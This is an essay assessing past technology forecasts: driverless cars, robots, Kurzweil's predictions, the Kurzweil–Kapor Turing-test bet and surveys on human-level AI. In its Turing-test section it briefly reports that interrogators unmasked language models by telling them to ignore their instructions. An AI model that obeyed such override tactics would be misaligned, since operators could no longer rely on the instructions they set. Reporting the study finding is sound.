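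Moravec was over-optimistic even about his own company, Seegrid, which made self-driving carts for warehouses. In October 2003 he expected its first product in about a year. Seegrid had sold its first dozen carts by late 2007, so the wait was about four times as long as he had predicted.

### From the desert to the city

DARPA held three driving contests that changed what people expected of driverless cars. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Nobody won, and the best vehicle travelled 7.4 miles before it broke down.

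Five vehicles completed a similar course of about 132 miles in October 2005. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. The longest distance driven had increased about eighteenfold in nineteen months. But the race was in the desert, with no oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and DARPA gave every team the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start.

The third contest, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic laws and deal with one another and with human drivers. Of the 35 teams that entered, six completed the 60-mile course. The winner was Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon had developed with General Motors. CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?* reported that one vehicle nearly charged into a building, and another pulled into the carport of a house and parked.

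### Cars for sale and taxis for hire

Two months after Boss won, GM said it would test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018. Owners would probably be able to use driverless mode on highways first and would still drive themselves on local streets. Larry Burns, GM's head of research, saw no technical reason this could not happen. The company thought the main obstacles might be regulation, liability, privacy and people's love of driving.

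Sebastian Thrun, who co-led the Stanford team, agreed that the goal was technically possible but correctly doubted that such cars would reach showrooms within a decade. He had been less cautious about military convoys in 2005.

GM met the testing date easily. In 2017 it began selling a Cadillac that could steer itself on mapped highways, but the driver had to keep watching the road, so the forecast for 2018 deserves half credit at most. In October 2025 GM announced that in 2028 it would sell a car that lets the driver look away on highways. If it does, the delay ratio will be 2.0. Other companies were somewhat faster. Mercedes, for example, began selling a system in Germany in 2022 that let drivers look away in slow motorway traffic.

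Forecasters became bolder as investment grew. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Thrun had started Google's project in 2009. It later became Waymo and opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, for a delay ratio of 1.6. *GM's Self-Driving Car Edges Silicon Valley* (Laing, 2018) reported that GM aimed to field a self-driving car for the masses in 2019. GM's subsidiary Cruise didn't begin charging for driverless taxi rides until 2022. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and California suspended the company's permits. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

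Waymo has since become a large business by the standards of the old forecasts. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that it was operating in 15 American cities in October 2026 and gave 15 million rides in 2025. Its cars cover about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

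The service is still growing. On 14 October Waymo let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Driverless taxis are therefore in regular use, but not wide use. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo accounts for about one in 16,000 of those miles.

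### Why a successful demonstration was a poor guide

Six cars finished DARPA's city course in 2007, but the public had to wait 13 years for a driverless taxi. One reason is that a short trip reveals very little about reliability. If a car fails at random once every $m$ miles on average, the chance that it completes $d$ miles without failing is

$$P = e^{-d/m}$$

A car that fails on average once every 200 miles has a 74% chance of completing a 60-mile course and a 52% chance of completing a 132-mile course. A car that fails on average once every 200,000 miles will almost certainly finish both. The two cars could easily do equally well in a single race, although only the second would be fit to sell.

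Waymo's cars still need help about as often as the worse car in this example. They had 161,824 remote-assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles, according to state regulator figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Such a stop is usually much less serious than a crash. Waymo can manage these stops because its staff can help the car, whereas a private owner would have to solve the problem alone. This is probably one reason driverless taxis arrived before driverless cars that people could buy.

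Rare accidents take far longer to measure. When GM made its forecast, about 42,000 people a year died on American roads, about one for every 70 million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company would need three times that distance, about 210 million miles, without a death, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need nearly ten years to cover the 210 million miles, which Waymo's present fleet drives in about a year.

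Moravec knew from selling robots that customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. He estimated that a robot had to work for six months before customers would forgive a mistake, while the best research robots could navigate office corridors for only days before getting lost. He still expected researchers to close the gap between a demonstration and a product within a decade.

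Cost also held robots back. Many factories wanted the mobile robots of the 1980s and 1990s, but some of the robots needed guide wires under the floor that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and others needed a specialist to reprogram them for every change of route. Moravec wrote that the machines were "technically successful" but "fizzled commercially". Waymo has not yet shown that its service makes money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California that quarter.

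Liability affects who can offer a driverless car. In 2008 nobody knew who would pay if one crashed. A taxi company can settle the question by owning the cars, insuring them and keeping them to streets it has mapped. It can also take them off certain roads, which would be hard for a carmaker with a million customers. Waymo, for example, stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026.

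Household robots also need hands for most chores. A car or a vacuum cleaner succeeds largely by avoiding objects, but a robot that clears a table has to grip glasses, forks and wet napkins without breaking or dropping them. Gates listed grasping among the abilities that had proved "extremely difficult". Moravec thought in 2008 that existing arms were good enough for manual work and that only the brain was missing. He was right that software was the larger obstacle, but he underestimated how hard it is to build a hand that is strong, delicate, cheap and durable.

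### Robots with hands

Humanoid robots have begun working in factories, mostly on narrow tasks. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had placed more than 90,000 metal parts into a welding fixture over about 1,250 hours, during an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It said the forearm was the part that failed most. The robots repeated one job in one place, which is much easier than housework.

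Homes are harder because each one is different. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robot software on 50 household tasks, such as tidying rooms and preparing food, in a detailed simulation. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots have probably improved since then, but that result was far from the "almost any simple chore" that Moravec had forecast for five years earlier. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have a remote human operator guide it through chores it had not learned.

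Robots are now achieving some of what the failed forecasts predicted, though not in the order Moravec expected. He forecast universal robots that followed fixed programs by 2020, and robots that learned from reward and punishment around 2033. Developers have instead moved almost directly to robots that learn. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that training a robot on its own successes and mistakes had more than doubled its working speed on some of the hardest tasks. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours in one run and folded unfamiliar laundry in a home it had not seen before. This is a real advance on the robots of the 2000s, but 13 hours is still far short of six months.

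## How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions?

Kurzweil counted 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or nearly so, while two groups of outside assessors put the figure at 42% and 30%. His predictions for 2019 were less accurate, and assessors judged about half of them plainly false. He was best at forecasting software and communications, and worst at forecasting virtual reality, medicine and new kinds of hardware. His best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still unresolved, though language models have passed shorter and easier versions of the test.

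Kurzweil is an American inventor who developed a reading machine for the blind and early speech-recognition software. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters that describe life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 as if he were already there. They contain enough dated claims for assessors to calculate the percentage that came true.

### Scoring the lists for 2009 and 2019

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions and that 102 were right or soon would be, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. By October he counted 147. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) grades them one by one and gives his evidence.

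Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *How We're Predicting AI* with Kaj Sotala, organised the first large outside assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people took part, one of whom graded every statement. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded separately and more harshly.

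Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. He asked volunteers to judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019, because the pandemic was changing daily life as they worked. Of the 46 volunteers, 34 returned a total of 3,078 grades, and 24 of those graded the whole list.

In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu compared the records of several futurists. For Kurzweil, Luu used a Wikipedia list of predictions that a magazine article had cited alongside the 86% figure.

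| Assessor | Predictions | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | Same chapter | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 66% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% | Not given | Not given |

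The grades for the 2019 predictions were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and just over 50% false. The volunteers disagreed a fair amount about individual statements. The standard deviation of each statement's grades averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale. It would have been 0 if everyone had agreed, 1.4 if the grades had been spread evenly, and 2 if half the volunteers had chosen each extreme.

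The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they graded false. All five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional images, including one about a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. The volunteers were most divided over whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". The answer depends on what "rarely" means and which students are counted.

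Most of Armstrong's volunteers probably came from an online forum whose readers are interested in AI, so they were not a random sample. Even so, disagreements of about one step on the scale can't explain why half the grades were the lowest possible.

### Why the scores differ so much

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy differ partly because assessors divided his text differently. They have counted 63 paragraphs, 108 predictions, 147 predictions and 172 statements in the same chapter on 2009. As John Rennie complained in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil often joined an accurate statement to a doubtful one. He correctly predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, but in the same sentence he predicted that they would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry".

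Kurzweil's score depends partly on how strictly assessors grade paragraphs that contain several claims. Armstrong graded ten random paragraphs and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten, and required every part to be right, gave Kurzweil 10–20%. If a paragraph makes four independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, grading them separately will give a score of about 70%, but the chance that the whole paragraph is right is only 0.7⁴, or 24%. The real gap is smaller because related claims tend to be right or wrong together.

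Splitting a prediction into parts can also create easy points. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, though local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". A scorer who counts these as two predictions has to give him half marks for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

Kurzweil called 12 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. Without those 12, he would still have rated 78% of his predictions correct, far above the volunteers' figures, so these near misses matter less than his critics sometimes suggest. He defended counting them by arguing that he had made his forecasts by decade, and that his opponents had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. This is reasonable, since the 30% rule would also allow a delay of a year or two.

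Most of the gap comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He predicted that music generated from listeners' brainwaves would be a popular genre, and graded this "partially correct" although he acknowledged that nobody had brought the technology to market and the company behind it was inactive. He graded his prediction of "actually useful" grammar checkers as correct, citing a test in which the best product fixed half of 20 common errors and Microsoft Word for Windows fixed none. He counted the printer on the desk, and proposed counting each processor core, to reach the predicted dozen computers on and around a typical person.

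Kurzweil also insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use in 2009. As evidence, he cited a forecast that one advanced type would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie used the same figure to argue against him.

Some of Kurzweil's correct predictions may deserve little credit because they were easy to make. Admirers praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the French were already doing this in 1987 on almost three million Minitel terminals, which the government had begun giving to telephone subscribers in 1981. In the 2019 list, the prediction with the best grade was that a human underclass would still exist. The second-best grade went to a more impressive prediction, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption yet databases would record almost everything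 they did.

Armstrong declined to adjust for the difficulty of the predictions, because correct ones look obvious afterwards. *Assessing Kurzweil* described even a 30% success rate as much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what rate to expect by chance for claims like these. A good comparison would have needed other people to write or grade the same kind of predictions in 1999. One reader proposed an easier check, showing half the assessors the opposite of each prediction to see whether they agreed with that too. There is no sign that anyone tried it.

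Luu's 7% is not directly comparable with the other scores because the Wikipedia list covered several books and its editors probably favored striking claims. Luu more usefully criticized Kurzweil's method of extending exponential trends and rounding the evidence up to fit them. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year within ten years. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Americans gained only about two years over the following decade.

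### Which subjects did he get right?

| Subject | Prediction | Date | Position at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | People widely use software to translate text | 2009 | True |
| Software | People create most text by dictation | 2009 | False; they typed it |
| Software | Neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use | 2019 | Right about neural networks |
| Devices | People mainly use portable computers | 2009 | True; laptops outsold desktops from late 2008 |
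| Devices | Computers are common in watches, rings and earrings | 2009 | False; smartwatches caught on after 2015 |
| Devices | Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a prevalent form of circuit | 2019 | False; chips were still silicon |
| Robots | Intelligent roads carry long-distance traffic | 2009 | False |
| Robots | Household robots are everywhere and reliable | 2019 | False, except for some vacuum cleaners and mowers |
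| Medicine | Bioengineered treatments have reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease | 2009 | Partly true |
| Medicine | Doctors routinely train in virtual reality with a sense of touch | 2009 | Partly true; simulators existed for some procedures |
| Warfare | Unmanned intelligent aircraft dominate warfare | 2009 | False |
| Warfare | Many flying weapons are the size of small birds or smaller | 2009 | False |
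| Warfare | Wars between nations are rare | 2009 | True |

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate for software that could spread over existing computers and networks. New hardware needs factories and buyers, and new treatments need years of trials, so exponential growth in computing did much less to speed them up. Even in software, he predicted what would exist more accurately than how many people would use it. Dictation software worked reasonably well in 2009, but most people still preferred a keyboard.

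The US death rate from heart disease fell from 259.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006. Kurzweil counted this as a success for bioengineering, but his explanation relied heavily on cholesterol and blood pressure drugs, only some of which he described as early examples of bioengineering.

Kurzweil defended his warfare predictions with facts that were true but did not prove them. He took the rapid growth in the number of American drones as proof that unmanned intelligent aircraft dominated warfare, but most of those drones were small, unarmed and controlled by people. As examples of weapons the size of small birds, he cited the Raven, which has a wingspan of 4.5 feet and carries no weapon, and machines still in development. He also marked as correct a prediction that bioengineered weapons would be the greatest threat to national security. Part of his evidence was a survey in which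 the top priority was securing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which it treated as one category.

### What has come true since 2019?

Some predictions that were false or doubtful in 2019 look much more accurate now. The delay ratios below all use 1999, when the book came out, as the starting year.

| Prediction | Date | When it came true | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most meetings and teaching take place remotely | 2019 | 2020, temporarily | 1.05 |
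| Most computing goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | 2019 | Probably by 2025, for neural networks | About 1.3 |
| Many reports, which experts dispute, that computers have passed the Turing test | 2019 | 2025, after an isolated case in 2014 | 1.3 |
| A telephone translates a call in the speaker's own voice | 2009 | 2025 | 2.6 |
| Unmanned aircraft dominate warfare | 2009 | About 2025, in Ukraine | 2.6 |

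Remote meetings and teaching became the norm because of the pandemic, although the technology had been good enough for years. Most people went back to classrooms once they could. Kurzweil was right that the technology would make remote meetings and teaching possible, but he could not have foreseen the pandemic.

Kurzweil's prediction of a translating telephone is a fairer test. A 1999 Christian Science Monitor review, *'Human' machines*, quoted his prediction that within ten years an English speaker could call a friend in Japan who would hear Japanese "in your voice". In 2010, Kurzweil defended the prediction by pointing to translation apps that had appeared a few months earlier. Google put something close to what he had described into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

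Kurzweil's forecast about warfare has come true in at least one major war, the one in Ukraine, though it is still an exaggeration to call most of the drones there "intelligent".

Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil might be right about events but ten years too early, or that everything might take twice as long as he expects. Neither correction fits these cases, whose ratios run from about 1 to 2.6. The table also omits predictions that still haven't come true. The 30% hit window for the 2019 list closed in 2025, so the predictions of household robots, nanotube circuits and convincing artificial touch missed even with that margin.

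### The Singularity Is Near

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* included ten predictions for 2010. Kurzweil graded seven correct, two essentially correct and one partially correct. The predictions looked only five years ahead, and some of the technology was already on sale. He told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" into clothing and the surroundings by 2010. IEEE Spectrum observed that if he just meant smartphones and other small devices, the BlackBerry phone had been out since 2002.

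Kurzweil's bolder predictions for 2010 failed. He expected full-immersion virtual reality to be available at any time. In his review, he called this essentially correct, citing 3D television and Microsoft's motion-sensing Kinect. Good consumer headsets arrived in 2016, which gives a delay ratio of 2.2. He also expected displays in glasses and contact lenses. Few people wear such displays in 2026, so if he meant they would be common, the ratio is already above 4.

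The book's most important date is for human-level AI, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the reasoning behind it. Kurzweil thought that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that models of the brain were close behind. He therefore expected engineers to have the hardware and software to imitate human intelligence, and computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

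Today's language models learned mostly from huge amounts of text rather than from brain scans. Nobody has scanned a whole human brain in enough detail to copy it, which Kurzweil expected by 2020–25. If a computer passes his test by 2029, he will have been right about the date largely for the wrong reason. His prediction would still count as correct, but people should be less confident in other forecasts that depend on the same reasoning, such as his expectation that most people will have neural implants in the 2020s.

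### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake was $20,000, which will go to a charity that the winner chose. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules, which are far more demanding than those of most Turing tests:

- A committee of three appoints the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat or name someone to fill it, and they agree on a neutral third member.
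- Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

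The ranking is the harder requirement. Imagine a computer that judges cannot tell from a person at all, and suppose that each judge labels exactly one of the four candidates as a machine. Each judge then has a three-in-four chance of calling the computer human, and the chance that at least two do so is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 + 3\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.84$$

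But in the ranking, a computer that imitated a human perfectly would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, and it has to finish in the top two. Its chance of doing so is only a little over one half, since ties count in its favour, so it could easily fail a trial through bad luck. Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many of a session's trials the computer has to pass, so the committee may have to decide.

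Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person, and that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience. The rules weaken this argument somewhat by allowing both the computer and the people to invent their life stories.

Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, Kapor would win the money but his own view of the future would be "essentially correct". The 30% rule supports this defence, since it counts a forecast made in 2002 for 2029 as a hit if it comes true by 2037. He would still lose the bet, because a bet needs a fixed deadline and he agreed to 2029.

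### Have computers passed already?

Language models can now pass a short Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play five-minute games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56%.

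Those results depended on instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without them, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. The games were short, with a median of eight messages. Of the interrogators who faced ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% took it for the human.

Questions about human experiences were among the interrogators' least effective, although Kapor's argument implies that a computer without a body should struggle with them. Interrogators did better when they said something strange or told the machine to ignore its instructions. Skilled judges with two hours would probably use these tactics far more often.

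The result was less lopsided in a follow-up by Jones and Bergen with 15-minute games, described in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time. The follow-up used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, so the smaller margin may be due to the model, the longer games or both.

Temtsin and colleagues' own experiment had no time limit, and in 37 games only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They concluded that claims of a pass were premature, but GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and is much weaker than the models of 2026. Their experiment is better evidence that five minutes is too short for the test than that current models would fail it.

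*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, in which the researchers had expected imitation to be harder for a model. After 36 games, 47% of the final verdicts were correct, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. This met the standard for a pass that the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games were too few to rule out that judges had a moderate ability to spot the machine.

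In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 there would be many reports of computers passing the Turing test under conditions that informed observers would not accept. In 2014 the organisers of one event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil did not accept this and expected a long period of dubious claims. By June 2026, Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) stated as fact that two language models had passed.

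None of these tests settles the bet. Each judge in the bet has two hours with every candidate, almost 50 times as long as interrogators had for each witness in the five-minute games. Kurzweil said in the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that 15 minutes was not enough. In September 2026 he still stood by 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on the Hungarian site itmania.hu. There is no public record of a session under the bet's rules, and Kurzweil has three years left to win. His chances look much better than in 2002, because models can already sustain long conversations. The remaining difficulty is to keep up a believable human character for two hours while judges try to expose the model.

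## When did researchers expect human-level AI, and how do their dates look now?

In surveys from the 2000s, the middle estimates for when human-level AI would arrive ranged from 2040 to 2085. Those dates are still ahead, and as of December 2026 researchers do not agree that human-level AI exists. But AI has reached some of the milestones on the way sooner than most specialists expected. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, named 2025 as the most likely year. That year has passed, but in his full forecast he gave slightly less than even odds that human-level AI would arrive by now.

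### Three surveys and three questions

In 2005 William Bainbridge of the U.S. National Science Foundation asked 26 people to predict when a long list of technologies would arrive. All of them had contributed to reports on the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The survey appeared in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2005). In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research answered an informal poll. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) presents the highlights of a March 2009 survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task.

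| Survey | Respondents | What they had to date | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts | The knowledge and computing power to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | 2085 |
| Dartmouth, 2006 | Unknown number of conference participants | Computers able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence" | After 2056 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | AI that passes a Turing test | 2040 |

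Part of the 45-year gap comes from differences in the questions. Holding a convincing conversation is easier than matching everything a brain does. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is more demanding still, and Muehlhauser has pointed out that some people at Dartmouth may have taken it to include consciousness. But Bainbridge got the latest date despite asking only when people would have the means to build such a machine, which should come before the machine itself.

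The respondents also differed. Few of Bainbridge's experts worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. Goertzel and colleagues described the Dartmouth group as handpicked academic AI researchers, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's view that many were probably students. His view is plausible because DARPA had paid for several dozen graduate students and young researchers to attend. Of the Dartmouth attendees who answered, 41% said "more than 50 years" and 41% said "never", so fewer than one in five expected success by 2056.

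All but four of the 21 respondents at AGI-09 were doing AI research, and the conference was for people trying to build general AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect such people to be too optimistic: optimists are more likely to join the field, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein got 888 answers to an online question about when AI would surpass human intelligence, with a median between 2030 and 2050, but the respondents seem to have been mostly acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast.

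AGI-09 had the best design of the three surveys. The organisers adapted their questions from a study of climate scientists' judgements about airborne particles, according to Baum (2010) in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*. They asked each person for a best guess and for the dates by which the chance would reach 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2075. This 55-year range shows how uncertain the median respondent was, and neither of the other surveys recorded anything like it.

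### The four milestones of AGI-09

The AGI-09 respondents dated four achievements separately, so part of their forecast can be scored now.

| Milestone | Some of the best guesses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve problems like a third-grade pupil, aged about eight | 38% said within 10–20 years | Reached on written tests |
| Pass a Turing test | 42% said within 10–20 years; median 2040 | Reached in short tests |
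| Do Nobel-quality science | A third said by the 2020s | Reached in mathematics |
| Become superhuman | 11 of 21 said by the 2040s | Reached only in some fields |

The percentages come from a blog post by one of the respondents, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Elhefnawy (2010), in another post with the same title, read the counts for the last two rows off the published chart. By the same reading, nine people answered "never" for superhuman AI.

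One expert told Goertzel and colleagues that better language software might pass a third-grade exam without being as clever as the children who take it. This was a good forecast. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo program answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam, but nobody thought it was as clever as a third-grader. Current language models can do far more than Aristo could, but a written test still measures only part of what a child can do.

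Models passed five-minute Turing tests in 2025. If those count, the median forecast of 2040 was too late, since its hit window under the 30% rule opens only in 2031. A strict scorer would wait to judge the forecast, because the AGI-09 organisers told respondents who asked that they should think of a one-hour conversation, as chatbots might trick judges in five minutes. Elhefnawy guessed in 2010 that specialists like these would err on the side of optimism, which was sensible but probably wrong on this milestone.

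The Nobel milestone needs interpretation because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves, but in November he and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily in their own proof, which needs no outside force.

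More results followed within weeks. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Any of these results would have won a person the highest prizes in mathematics, so the milestone has been reached in that field. A guess of 2029 has a delay ratio of 17/20, or 0.85, which is a comfortable hit.

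The evidence from laboratory science is less clear. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but people chose the problem and designed the system. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a late-stage trial a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four more years. AI can check a proof within hours, but testing a drug in patients takes years. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science*, about 41% of 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

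The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as the other milestones, and so far this is right. They disagreed about the order of the rest. Some argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its abilities and fake human quirks to pass as human. Machines did have to do this, but it turned out to be easy, at least in five-minute tests. If only a long test with expert judges counts, Nobel-quality work came first, as this group's argument implied.

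Researchers were less successful at predicting how AI would move towards human level. In *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), most respondents favoured "integrative designs" that combined many techniques. Today's systems do combine several, but nearly all depend on one, training very large neural networks. The respondents also thought that an extra $100 billion a year would bring the dates forward by only a few years, and several expected so much money to slow research down. (Because of a typing error, some of them had read $1 billion.) Companies now spend more than $100 billion a year on AI, and progress has been fast. We can't know how fast it would have been without the money, but the idea that large budgets would slow research down looks wrong.

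### Shane Legg's probabilities

Legg was studying neuroscience at University College London at the end of 2009, when he wrote the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He said that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that sceptics would deny it when it happened. He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean, and was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He based this forecast on fast-growing computing power and on what neuroscientists were learning about how the brain learns from reward.

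Two years later Legg kept the same dates and called the distribution log-normal, on the assumption that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so a long delay is more likely than an equally large early arrival. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, then

$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu - \sigma^2} \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu} \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

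Legg did not say when the wait began. Suppose that it began at the end of 2009, which makes the mode 16 years and the mean 19. Dividing the mean by the mode removes $\mu$:

$$\frac{19}{16} = e^{3\sigma^2/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{19}{16}} \approx 0.34$$

The median is then $16\,e^{\sigma^2}$, or about 17.9 years, which falls near the end of 2027. By the end of 2026, 17 years have passed, and the probability of arrival is

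$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 17 - \ln 17.9}{0.34}\right) \approx 0.44$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. The choice of starting point makes little difference. If the wait began at the end of 2011, when Legg named the distribution, the probability is 43%.

Even if human-level AI does not exist at the end of 2026, Legg's forecast will not have failed, because he gave that outcome a 56% chance. He thought 2025 was the most likely single year but gave it a probability of only about 7%, so quoting it as "Legg's prediction" makes him sound much more certain than he was.

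The fitted curve does not quite match Legg's other numbers. Its middle 90% runs from 2020 to 2041, and it leaves an 11% chance of arrival after 2036, whereas a 90% range ending then with equal tails would leave 5%. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, a wider spread than the curve's. He probably had a rough shape in mind rather than a formula, so the 44% is accurate to within perhaps ten percentage points.

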